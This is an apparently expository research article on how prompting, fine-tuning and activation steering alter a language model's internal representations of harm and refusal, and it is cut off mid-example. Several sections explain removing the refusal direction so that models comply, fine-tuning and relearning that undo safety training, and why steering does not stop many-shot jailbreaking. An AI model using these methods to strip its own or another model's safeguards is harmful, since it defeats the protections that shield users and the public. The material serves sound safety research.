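# How deeply prompting, fine-tuning and steering change a language model's internal representations

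## The four interventions and the ways of measuring their depth

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It learns from enormous collections of text, including material its developers do not want it to repeat, such as instructions for making weapons. Developers have four common ways to stop that output: forbidding it in a prompt, training the model further on example answers, training it further on judgments of which answers are better, and directly editing the numbers it computes while it runs. All four can produce the same refusal to the same request, but they change different things inside the model, which affects how easily somebody can get the harmful output back.

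### Hidden states and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out what a layer does to the hidden state xᵢ of the token at position i:

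x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

next layer's xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attn is attention, which brings in information from the tokens up to and including this one. MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Both add their output to the hidden state, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into one score (a logit) per token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

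Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a vector inserted at layer 10 persists through later layers unless one of them cancels it. Attention draws on all earlier tokens, so one sentence at the start of a conversation can alter the hidden states of every token after it.

A model's representation of a concept is the way information about that concept is arranged across its hidden states. Most work on harm assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that hidden states for harmful requests lie further along some vector than those for harmless ones. Steering can work even if the hypothesis doesn't hold for every concept; *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) points out that approximate linear structure is enough.

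### What each intervention touches

Ostermann and colleagues sort the methods by what they modify. Prompting modifies the input, fine-tuning modifies the weights (the numbers that training produces), and steering modifies the activations.

Prompting is the lightest of the four interventions. An instruction such as "decline requests for dangerous information" changes the hidden states of the tokens that follow it but none of the model's weights, so removing the instruction returns the model to its original state.

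Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the model's training on pairs of requests and desired responses, adjusting the weights to make those responses more probable. For safety, the pairs match harmful requests with refusals. The same procedure works equally well with pairs that match harmful requests with answers that comply, so studies use SFT both as a safety measure and as an attack on one. Many studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

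Preference training also changes weights, but it learns from comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score highly with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. SFT only gives the model responses to imitate, while a preference pair also includes one to move away from. Experiments are needed to tell whether this makes preference training change the model's internal representations more deeply.

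Activation steering needs a vector, usually computed as a difference of means. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes running the model on a set of prompts that show a concept and a set that do not, averaging each set's hidden states at some layer, and subtracting one average from the other.

v = μ₊ − μ₋

There are then two things to do with it. To strengthen the concept, add the vector to the hidden state h while the model runs:

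h ← h + αv

The steering strength, α, is hard to choose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified transformer, and checked on eleven language models, that as α increases, most tokens rise in probability, peak and then fall, with the unwanted ones peaking earlier. Steering is therefore useful in a middle range of α, and beyond it the output degrades.

To take the concept out, scale the vector to length one, call it d, and subtract the part of h that lies along it:

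h ← h − d(dᵀh)

Here dᵀh is a single number, the component of h along d. The subtraction sets this component to zero and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at only one layer but remove the direction at every layer and token position, so that no layer can reintroduce it. They did this with the refusal direction, whose presence makes a model decline a request and whose removal makes it comply. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes a side effect of removal. The projection removes all linearly accessible information about the concept, but it does not guarantee that the model can process the remaining vector properly, and one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense.

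Steering need not stay temporary. Arditi and colleagues show that removing a direction from hidden states is mathematically the same as editing each matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

W ← W − d(dᵀW)

Embedded steering edits the model's weights, so anyone who downloads them gets the steered model with no extra code. This blurs the division between changing weights and changing activations. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats both as one family of methods, which first identify how the model represents a concept and then use the result to modify either activations or weights.

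### Unlearning, the comparison case

Unlike these four methods, unlearning is meant to remove what a model learned from particular data, which makes it a useful comparison. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. Researchers split the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and the unlearned model should behave like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training that second model takes far too much compute in practice, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as whether the unlearned model has low accuracy on questions about the forget set and normal accuracy elsewhere.

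That leaves a lot of room for methods to pass without removing the data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates methods intended to remove data from methods intended to suppress it. The main removal method is gradient ascent, which maximizes the ordinary training loss on the forget set. Suppression methods only restrict the model's output, so the model may still encode the data. These include fine-tuning the model to answer "I don't know", putting guiding examples in the prompt, and redirecting hidden states. Much of what is called unlearning is therefore SFT, prompting or steering applied to a set of facts. The survey also reviews evidence that many methods built for removal work as suppression in practice.

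*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about what these methods can do for legal compliance. The same mistake is easy to make in safety work, where someone may conclude that a model has forgotten a procedure because it has stopped reciting it.

### Four different things about harm

When a user types "How do I make a nerve agent at home?", at least four facts about the model are relevant, and a study of one is weak evidence about the others.

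Harm recognition means that the model's hidden states for the nerve agent question differ consistently from those for "How do I make soap at home?", regardless of how it responds. Refusal means that the model declines. Hazardous knowledge means that the weights encode the chemistry. A small model may comply but get the chemistry wrong, while a large one may have all the chemistry in its weights and still decline. The nerve agent question cannot reveal a harmful tendency, but the soap question would if the model volunteered a recipe that burns the user's hands.

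People confuse harm recognition with refusal more often than any other pair, because a well-behaved model refuses exactly the requests it recognizes as harmful. But models sometimes refuse harmless requests and accept harmful ones, and the summary post for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these cases to distinguish the two. The paper reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and finds that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely affects its recognition of them as harmful.

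That result is about recognition, and it does not show whether the fine-tuned model knows enough to do damage or has become inclined to. Inclination is a real concern because some models fine-tuned on unsafe material in one narrow area also behave badly in unrelated areas, which is known as emergent misalignment. Results about knowledge can likewise be mistaken for results about recognition. An unlearning experiment that removes facts about pathogens does not make the model better at recognising dangerous requests, and may make it worse if recognition relied on those facts.

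### Five meanings of "deep"

People who call safety training "shallow", or hope that some new method goes "deep", can mean any of the following:

1. The change outlasts the context. It is still there in a fresh conversation with no special prompt and no extra code running.
2. The change moves activations far from where they would otherwise be.
3. The change occurs in early layers, so that most of the model's computation happens downstream of it.
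4. The change removes information, so that nothing in the model allows anyone to reconstruct it.
5. The change resists reversal by further training, prompting or editing.

It would be convenient if these rose and fell together. They do not, and a few cases are enough to see why.

A long system prompt can alter hidden states from the first layers onward, possibly by a large distance, so it may count as deep under the second and third meanings, though by construction it does not under the first. A steering vector moves a hidden state by α times the length of v. The experimenter chooses this distance, so a large distance alone does not show whether the model lost information.

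Embedded steering, which writes the removal of a direction into the weights, produces the same hidden states on every prompt as removing that direction at run time. Measurements of activations therefore can't distinguish the two, even though the run-time removal lasts only while its code is running and the embedded removal is saved with the model.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to how deeply a model has changed. Xu and colleagues found unlearned models whose scores had collapsed while their internal representations stayed largely intact. Small changes near the output layer can ruin a model's answers without changing much in earlier layers. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that likewise reports that changes in representations and forgetting in behaviour need not occur together.

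The fifth meaning has a further ambiguity. Ostermann and colleagues describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse, and prompting and steering as easy to reverse. They mean that a user who wants the original model back can delete a prompt but cannot easily undo a training run. An attacker only needs the suppressed behaviour to return, even if the resulting model differs from the original. Fine-tuning that is hard to reverse in Ostermann and colleagues' sense can therefore be trivial for an attacker to defeat.

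How well a change resists reversal also depends on the method used to reverse it. Xu and colleagues studied models that had collapsed under repeated unlearning requests. Adversarial prompts, reduced numerical precision and worked examples in the context all failed to restore these models, but brief fine-tuning succeeded. They classify outcomes by whether such fine-tuning restores performance on the forget set, and by whether unlearning also ruined performance on everything else. Some models permanently lose both the target knowledge and their general abilities. A test that measured only resistance to reversal would count this damage as a deep change. The goal of unlearning is to permanently remove only the target, which the paper found exceptionally hard to do, with only one case that appeared to achieve it.

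### The instruments

Each instrument speaks to some of these meanings and is blind to others.

Cosine similarity compares two directions, say the harm direction before fine-tuning and after:

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so a cosine of 0.5 indicates a strong resemblance.

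Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of hidden states. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. Run the same n prompts through two models, or through one model before and after an intervention, and stack the hidden states as the rows of two tables, X and Y. Centre each column by subtracting its mean. Then

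CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The idea is to work out, within each model, how similar every pair of prompts is, and then to compare those two patterns. A score of 1 means that the patterns match up to scale.

By design, the score stays the same when all the hidden states are rotated together or multiplied by the same number. Adding the same steering vector to every row doesn't change it either, because centring subtracts the vector again. But Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that shifting part of the data far enough in one direction can lower the score, even though the same straight boundary still separates the classes with the same margin. Shifting a single example can be enough. With n examples, the score then approaches a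 limit that includes a factor of about 1/n, so it is close to zero for a large dataset. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists such shifts among the known manipulations that leave function unaffected.

CKA can also miss changes that matter, which is a worse failure for the study of harm. Davari and colleagues report that Ding and colleagues found CKA hardly changes when someone deletes the low-variance directions of a representation, even when the deletion significantly reduces what a classifier can extract. A harm direction is one among thousands, so it could disappear without much effect on the CKA score.

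A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property, such as whether the request was harmful. Most are linear, which amounts to choosing a direction and a threshold. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) distinguishes between frozen and refitted probes, the most important distinction for before-and-after comparisons. Researchers train a frozen probe before the intervention and apply it unchanged afterwards, but they retrain a refitted probe on the new hidden states. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information is still there but is encoded differently. If both fail, the information may be gone, or it may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that frozen and refitted accuracy changed differently across publicly released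 versions of OLMo-2 7B, from the base model through SFT and DPO, so a study that reports only one can mislead.

When a frozen probe fails on a fine-tuned model, part of the failure may come from a threshold that no longer fits. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied frozen harm probes to models after a compromising fine-tune. With the original threshold, accuracy ranged from 0.500, which is pure guessing, to 0.848. Resetting only the threshold, using harmless prompts, raised the bottom of the range to 0.595. An offset therefore explains part of the apparent loss, but not all of it, at least in the worst cases.

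A frozen probe can also keep working when a low cosine indicates that the direction has rotated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this for models trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs. If the gap between harmful and harmless hidden states keeps its length but turns until its cosine with the old direction is 0.5, the gap along the old direction is still half as large as before, which is often enough for a classifier.

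In activation patching, a researcher records a hidden state from one run of a model, copies it into the same place in another run, and checks whether the output changes. Both runs can use the same model with different prompts, or the hidden state can be copied from the original model into its fine-tuned version. Ostermann and colleagues note that patching is the same kind of intervention as steering, but used for analysis. Unlike a probe, patching can show that a particular hidden state is enough to change the answer.

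Relearning tests the fifth meaning directly and bears on the fourth. The researcher briefly fine-tunes the model and measures how fast the suppressed knowledge returns. This speed should be compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge, because any capable model can learn facts it is taught. The choice of fine-tuning data matters just as much. Xu and colleagues match its size to the forget set and draw it from the forget set itself, from related retained data, or from unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several findings of recovery after training on text with little or no connection to the forgotten material. These findings are the strongest evidence that the knowledge remained in the model, because text that does not contain the answers cannot have taught them.

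Internal measurements can help predict how an unlearned model will respond to relearning. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that a score for how accessible the forgotten knowledge remained inside a model predicted how readily the model would recover it, but not which facts would come back.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

Probes carry much of the evidence on harm recognition, and there are two distinct ways to read too much into them.

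One problem with probing is that the probe itself may have learned the task. A hidden state contains a lot of information, including the identity of the words, and a flexible enough classifier with enough data can extract almost any labelling from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this while probing the language model ELMo for parts of speech. They added a control task in which every word type received a random tag that stayed the same each time the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

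A linear probe and a more flexible neural-network probe were almost equally accurate on parts of speech (97.2% and 97.3%), but the linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags and the neural-network probe scored 92.8%. This gave the linear probe a selectivity of 26.0 points and the neural-network probe only 4.5. Raw accuracy can also be misleading when comparing layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). A study that ranks layers, or models before and after training, by raw probe accuracy can therefore get the order wrong.

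*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that a baseline is needed but objects to this one, arguing that a task best solved by pure memorisation looks nothing like language. Current work still uses the idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, restates it as a general test and adds that low selectivity leaves it unclear what the probe exploited.

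The random-word version is hard to apply directly to harm, because the label belongs to a whole request. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt it. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, probes trained on the unshuffled labels score higher than this control by about 0.28 on average in a Llama model and by about 0.26 in a Qwen model.

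Subject matter can confound harm probes, much as position can confound other probes. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, took harmful instructions from safety-testing datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Those sets differ in topic and tone as well as in harm. A classifier or a difference of means will pick up all of these differences unless the researcher matches the prompts on topic and tone.

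Even a perfect control task does not rule out the other mistake, which is to assume that information affects what the model does because a probe can decode it cleanly. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1, and let the final hidden state contain Z exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score depends on Z but is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the hidden state still recovers Z every time, including when the model's answer is wrong.

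To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on recalling which item goes with which name. At the end of training, the model got 271 trials wrong. Steering its hidden states towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of them, while a random vector of the same size corrected 21. This shows that the direction can affect the output, but they note that it doesn't show the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering it.

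## Theory of how prompts, weight updates and steering vectors relate

Ostermann and colleagues compare a model's computation to a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering diverts the path partway along. Mathematically, the three methods overlap. Adding a steering vector is the same as changing a bias, removing a direction is the same as editing certain matrices, and a prompt affects any single token exactly as a small edit to the weights would. We therefore can't tell from the type of intervention how far the hidden states have moved or what information is left in them.

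### Adding a vector changes a bias

A linear layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, the bias. If a researcher adds a steering vector v with strength α to the layer's output, then

y = (Wh + b) + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

so the steered layer computes the same thing as an unsteered layer with bias b + αv. Steering the layer's input also amounts to a new bias, because W(h + αv) + b = Wh + (b + αWv).

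A bias acts on every token, so the equivalence holds only when the steering vector is added at every token. It also requires the layer to have a bias, and many recent models have none. Gemma and Llama, the open models from Google and Meta, have dropped their biases (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025, *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*). To store a steering vector in such a model, a developer has to add a bias or adjust some other parameter.

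Adding a fixed vector to the hidden states at a layer erases no information there. The difference between any two states, h₁ − h₂, stays the same because the added vector cancels. The output can still change a great deal, because every later layer receives shifted states.

### Removing a direction edits the matrices

Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the refusal direction by replacing each matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W − ddᵀW, where d is the refusal direction scaled to length one. The new matrix equals PW, where P = I − ddᵀ and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a hidden state h by P gives Ph = h − d(dᵀh), which is h with its component along d removed.

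The residual stream is a running sum, so the hidden state at any layer has the form

h = e + W₁u₁ + W₂u₂ + …

Here e is the token's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer), and each uⱼ is the vector that an attention or MLP block multiplies by its last matrix, Wⱼ. Multiplying a sum by P is the same as multiplying each term by P:

Ph = Pe + (PW₁)u₁ + (PW₂)u₂ + …

and PW = W − ddᵀW, which is the edit.

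The blocks in the edited model also compute the same uⱼ as they would under removal at run time. The first block receives Pe in both cases, so it computes the same u₁. Its edited matrix writes PW₁u₁, which has no component along d, so the second block also receives the same input in both cases. The same argument applies to every later layer.

If d is the first coordinate axis, the edit sets the first row of every W to zero, so no block can write to that coordinate.

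The equivalence holds only if the developer edits everything that writes into the residual stream, including the embeddings and any output biases. The edit then matches removing d at every layer and token, not at a single layer. The equivalence is also inexact for models like Gemma, which rescale each coordinate after a block's last matrix, because rescaling can give the output a component along d again.

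Unlike adding a vector, removing a direction d can lose information, because two hidden states that differ only along d become identical. Any copy of that information in other directions remains. The algebra also doesn't determine whether later fine-tuning would undo the edit.

The matrix ddᵀW is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, also learns low-rank changes to weight matrices, so ordinary training could arrive at the same edit without anyone computing a direction.

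### For one token, a prompt acts as a rank-one update

Prompts change no weights, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a given token is identical to the effect of a weight update. The derivation takes a few lines. Let a be the vector that enters a block's MLP for some token when the prompt is absent, and a + δ the vector that enters when the prompt is present. The difference, δ, is what attention has brought in from the prompt. The MLP's first matrix, W, turns this input into

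W(a + δ) = Wa + Wδ

The task is to find a change ΔW that gives the same result from a alone, so that (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ. This requires ΔW·a = Wδ, and one solution is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

To check it, multiply by a. The product aᵀa equals ‖a‖², which cancels, leaving Wδ.

Many other matrices satisfy the requirement, but ΔW has the smallest Frobenius norm. Any solution M must turn a vector of length ‖a‖ into one of length ‖Wδ‖, so its norm is at least ‖Wδ‖/‖a‖, which is exactly the norm of ΔW. ΔW also has no effect on inputs at right angles to a.

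In a real transformer, the vector a + δ also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the missing δ must be restored there too, which can be done by adding it to the MLP's output bias. A prompt's effect on one token thus splits into a rank-one edit to a weight matrix and a steering vector added to the output. Dherin and colleagues computed both parts for every layer of a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. With both changes applied, the model without the prompt matched the original model with the prompt to about one part in a million.

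However, ΔW depends on both a and δ, which differ from token to token. If W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and one token has a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), the formula gives an update that adds the first coordinate to the second. This update has no effect on a token with a = (0, 1), even though the prompt may have shifted that token too. Each token therefore needs its own update, including each one the model generates. Dherin and colleagues conclude that no single fixed update can represent a prompt exactly in a general transformer.

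The theorem also cannot show that reading a prompt resembles being trained on it, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues tested that resemblance in a separate experiment. They gave a pretrained transformer linear regression examples in its prompt and, separately, fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples. Both procedures reduced the test error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight updates pointed in similar directions. This result is suggestive, but linear regression is very different from safety training.

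Later papers extended the algebra to more realistic models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers tokens at any position and blocks at any depth. Goldwaser and colleagues cover Gemma, Llama and most other common designs by working upwards one layer at a time. They update the first block so that its output without the prompt matches its output with the prompt. The second block then receives the right input, and it and each later block can be updated in the same way.

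They tested this on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a Martian weather forecast by an annoyed robot, recomputing the weights for every token. At 32-bit precision, the patched model chose the same token as the original every time. At 16-bit precision, agreement fell to 87.5% because the Gemma update divides by numbers that may be close to zero. A more stable version of the update restored agreement to 100%.

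Goldwaser and colleagues also observe that infinitely many weight updates would produce the same output. In principle the last layer could absorb the whole prompt, although this runs into practical problems. They spread the update over all layers to keep it small in each one. A prompt's effect on the output could therefore come from changes throughout the network or only at the very end, and the equivalence doesn't show which layers are responsible. They also note that showing that weights could absorb a prompt does not show that a transformer runs this procedure when it reads one.

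### Averaging the updates into one

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the best single update to stand in for all the separate ones. They run the model on example texts with and without an instruction and record aᵢ and δᵢ for each token i. If the replacement must be one vector, the choice that minimises the total squared error is the mean:

δ̄ = (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / n

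This is a difference of means, the usual recipe for a steering vector, computed on texts with and without an instruction. The recipe therefore gives the best constant approximation to what the instruction does, a justification its inventors did not start from.

For the matrix part, they choose the M that minimises the sum of ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖² over all tokens. The solution is

M = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

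provided the second sum has an inverse. The first sum collects the rank-one updates without their denominators, and the inverse corrects for overlap between the tokens' inputs. In practice they apply the updates in small steps, layer by layer, with a penalty on large matrices.

On Gemma 3 1B, the patched model without the instruction added and multiplied lists of numbers as well as the original model did with the instruction. In rewriting toxic comments politely, the patched model reduced their toxicity score from 90.5% to 6.2%, and the prompted original reduced it to 6.7%. But the patched model's rewrites were somewhat less similar in meaning to the reference rewrites, scoring 62.2 against 68.1 on a standard measure.

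Averaging reduced performance on other tasks. Accuracy at naming a country's capital fell from 79.0% with the prompt to 47.6% with the patch, even though the prompted and patched models had the same facts available. When Mazzawi and colleagues used the method to insert a made-up dictionary, the patched model recalled 91% of 32 entries, but did much worse when the questions used a different template from the one used to compute the patch. A fixed update can therefore imitate a prompt closely on one task and poorly on another. We also cannot tell from the patched model's polite output whether it still recognises the original comment as toxic.

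### Fine-tuning as a shift in activations

The reverse translation, from weight updates into activation shifts, is the subject of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). In one sense it is trivial. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract their hidden states:

δh = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Adding δh, the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' hidden states, to the original hidden state reproduces the fine-tuned one exactly. But δh is different for every token, as is the weight update that reproduces a prompt's effect. The important question is whether something much simpler than the full list of differences would work nearly as well.

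Adila and colleagues begin with small changes. The MLP in most current models has the form

W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If someone shifts the input by a small Δh, the effect travels through the terms W_gΔh and W_uΔh. If fine-tuning changes the matrices slightly instead, ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h appear in exactly the same places. Fine-tuning also changes W_d, the last matrix, which adds a term that steering the input does not have. Steering after the MLP can account for this term, and steering after the whole block, once the residual stream has rejoined, can also account for changes to attention. All this ignores products of small changes, so it becomes less accurate as the changes grow.

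Adila and colleagues then trained small steering modules at the end of every block, leaving the original weights unchanged. Across six reasoning and mathematics benchmarks and four models with one to eight billion parameters, the average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters. These modules compute a different shift for each input. With only a fixed vector at each layer, the average gap widened to between 1.7 and 4.7 points, and it reached 11.8 points on one long-context task with Qwen 3 4B. The results support describing fine-tuning as an activation shift but give less support to describing that shift as constant. They also compare only accuracy, and two models with the same accuracy may have quite different hidden states.

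Even input-dependent steering cannot fully replace fine-tuning. In a block that outputs x + W₂F(x), where x is the residual stream and F(x) is computed inside the MLP, fine-tuning W₂ changes only the second term. Multiplying the block's output by a steering matrix changes both terms together. Adila and colleagues prove that combining the two methods can produce functions that neither can produce alone. When they trained both at once on a reasoning task, the two components at first learned nearly the same change. They had to force the components to learn different changes to benefit from combining them.

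### Preference against utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put fine-tuning and steering into a single formula and compare what happens as each gets stronger:

y = (W + α₁ΔW)h + (b + α₂Δb)

Steering changes only the bias b, LoRA changes only the weight matrix W, and unrestricted fine-tuning of a layer changes both. After training, multiplying a weight update by a coefficient α₁ adjusts its strength, just as scaling a steering vector does.

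They separate two effects of turning up the strength. Preference is how strongly the model favours answers that show a concept, such as a power-seeking answer over a modest one. Utility is whether it still gives a sensible answer of either kind. For a question with one answer of each kind, A₊ and A₋, they define

preference = log P(A₊) − log P(A₋)

utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

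This separation assumes that the chance of giving a valid answer does not depend on which concept the answer shows. The definition of utility is also strict for open-ended questions, because any answer other than the two listed counts as a failure.

Tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B covered psychopathic and power-seeking answers and a set of general concepts. Preference rose roughly linearly at small intervention strengths, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides. The curves had similar shapes for steering vectors, LoRA and direct changes to a layer's weights.

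Xu, Wu and colleagues explain this by supposing that training confines hidden states to a thin region, or manifold, and that later layers handle states outside it badly. A formula based on this idea fits most of the curves with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) above 0.95, although the worst fit is 0.83. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants, so a good fit is weak evidence for the manifold. The curves are similar whether or not this explanation is right, and their similarity suggests that weight changes are no less likely than steering to damage a model when pushed too far. Xu, Wu and colleagues note that they left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

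### Matching a prompt through attention

A prompt acts once, at the start of the text, while steering usually acts at every token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask whether steering a single token can have the same effect as adding a prompt token. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each earlier token. Suppose that the last input token has weight w₁ and value z₁, and that an added prompt token would have weight w₂ and value z₂. The average stays the same without the added token if the existing token takes on

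weight w₁ + w₂ and value (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Zhu and Zhu prove that one vector added to the existing token's hidden state can achieve both, provided some direction changes the token's attention weight without affecting its value. They prove this for one attention head, with all other hidden states held fixed.

The matching vector depends on which token is attending. For other tokens, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from a set on which the match is exact. This set generally shrinks as the prompt gets longer or more tokens are steered. In measurements on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the match got worse with distance and, in most cases, with the number of tokens.

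This led them to try applying ordinary steering vectors to only the first one to five positions, starting from the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this short steering often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave and preserved more of the model's general ability. In one case, steering a single token made the model begin its reply to a request for drug synthesis with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

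Such a refusal can occur without a lasting internal change, because the word "Sorry" becomes part of the text and a model that has started to apologise is likely to continue. Zhu and Zhu give this and a persistent internal state as possible explanations, but their experiments do not distinguish the two. They also do not claim that prompting and steering are equivalent when the model generates freely.

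### Steering as a prior, examples as evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) relate prompting and steering through behaviour instead of matrices. They treat a model as if it assigned a probability to some concept, for example that it should answer as a psychopath would. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the concept equal its log odds before any evidence (the prior) plus a term for the evidence.

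If hidden states represent the concept along a direction, steering along that direction with strength α adds a constant multiple of α to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. That makes steering a change to the prior. Examples in the prompt supply evidence. In an ideal reasoner every consistent example would add the same amount, but earlier work found that each further example adds less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the evidence from N examples grow as a power of N below one:

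log odds = β + kα + γN^(1−s)

The prior log odds β, the steering effect k, the evidence weight γ and the discount s are constants to fit. The sigmoid function converts the log odds to a probability.

The formula makes three predictions. The probability of answering in character should follow an S-curve in N^(1−s), and another S-curve in the steering strength. The two effects should also add up in the log odds, so that the number of examples needed to reach even odds is

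N* = [−(β + kα) / γ]^(1/(1−s))

With made-up values β = −4, k = 2, γ = 1 and s = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. Steering towards the persona with α = 1 lowers this to 4, and steering away from it with α = −1 raises it to 36.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The prompts contained up to 128 examples, and the main personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of moral nihilism. For Llama-3.1-8B, predicted probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the observed probabilities at r = 0.98, and predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at r = 0.97. The overall fit was about as good for two other small models and for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It was weaker, at 0.87, for harmless traits that the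 model already tended to show.

The account has limits. With very strong steering, the answers approached an even split between yes and no, however many examples the prompt contained. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than single responses. It covers only behaviour, so a close fit can't show whether a persona's internal representation has changed.

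The account implies that steering a model away from a harmful persona does not fully protect it from many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model gives harmful answers too. Steering raises N*, the number of examples the attacker needs, but N* remains finite for any steering strength in the range where the formula works, as long as examples keep adding evidence.

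### A worked example of what remains

An example with four made-up hidden states, each with three coordinates, shows how the instruments can give conflicting results for the same intervention. Two states come from harmful requests, (4, 1, 0.5) and (4, 3, 0.5), and two from harmless ones, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0). A frozen probe classifies a state as harmful if its first coordinate exceeds 2, so it classifies all four correctly before any intervention. The probe can stand in for the later layers of a model that refuses any request those layers classify as harmful.

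Steering by (−3, 0, 0) moves the harmful states to (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 3, 0.5), and the harmless ones to (−3, 1, 0) and (−3, 3, 0). Every first coordinate is now below the frozen probe's threshold of 2, so the probe classifies every state as harmless. CKA stays at 1, as it does whenever every state shifts by the same vector. A refitted probe with its threshold at −1 again separates the two classes perfectly.

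Now remove the first coordinate instead. The harmful states become (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0.5), the harmless ones become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and the frozen probe again calls everything harmless. To compute CKA, subtract each column's mean. The rows of X, the original states, become

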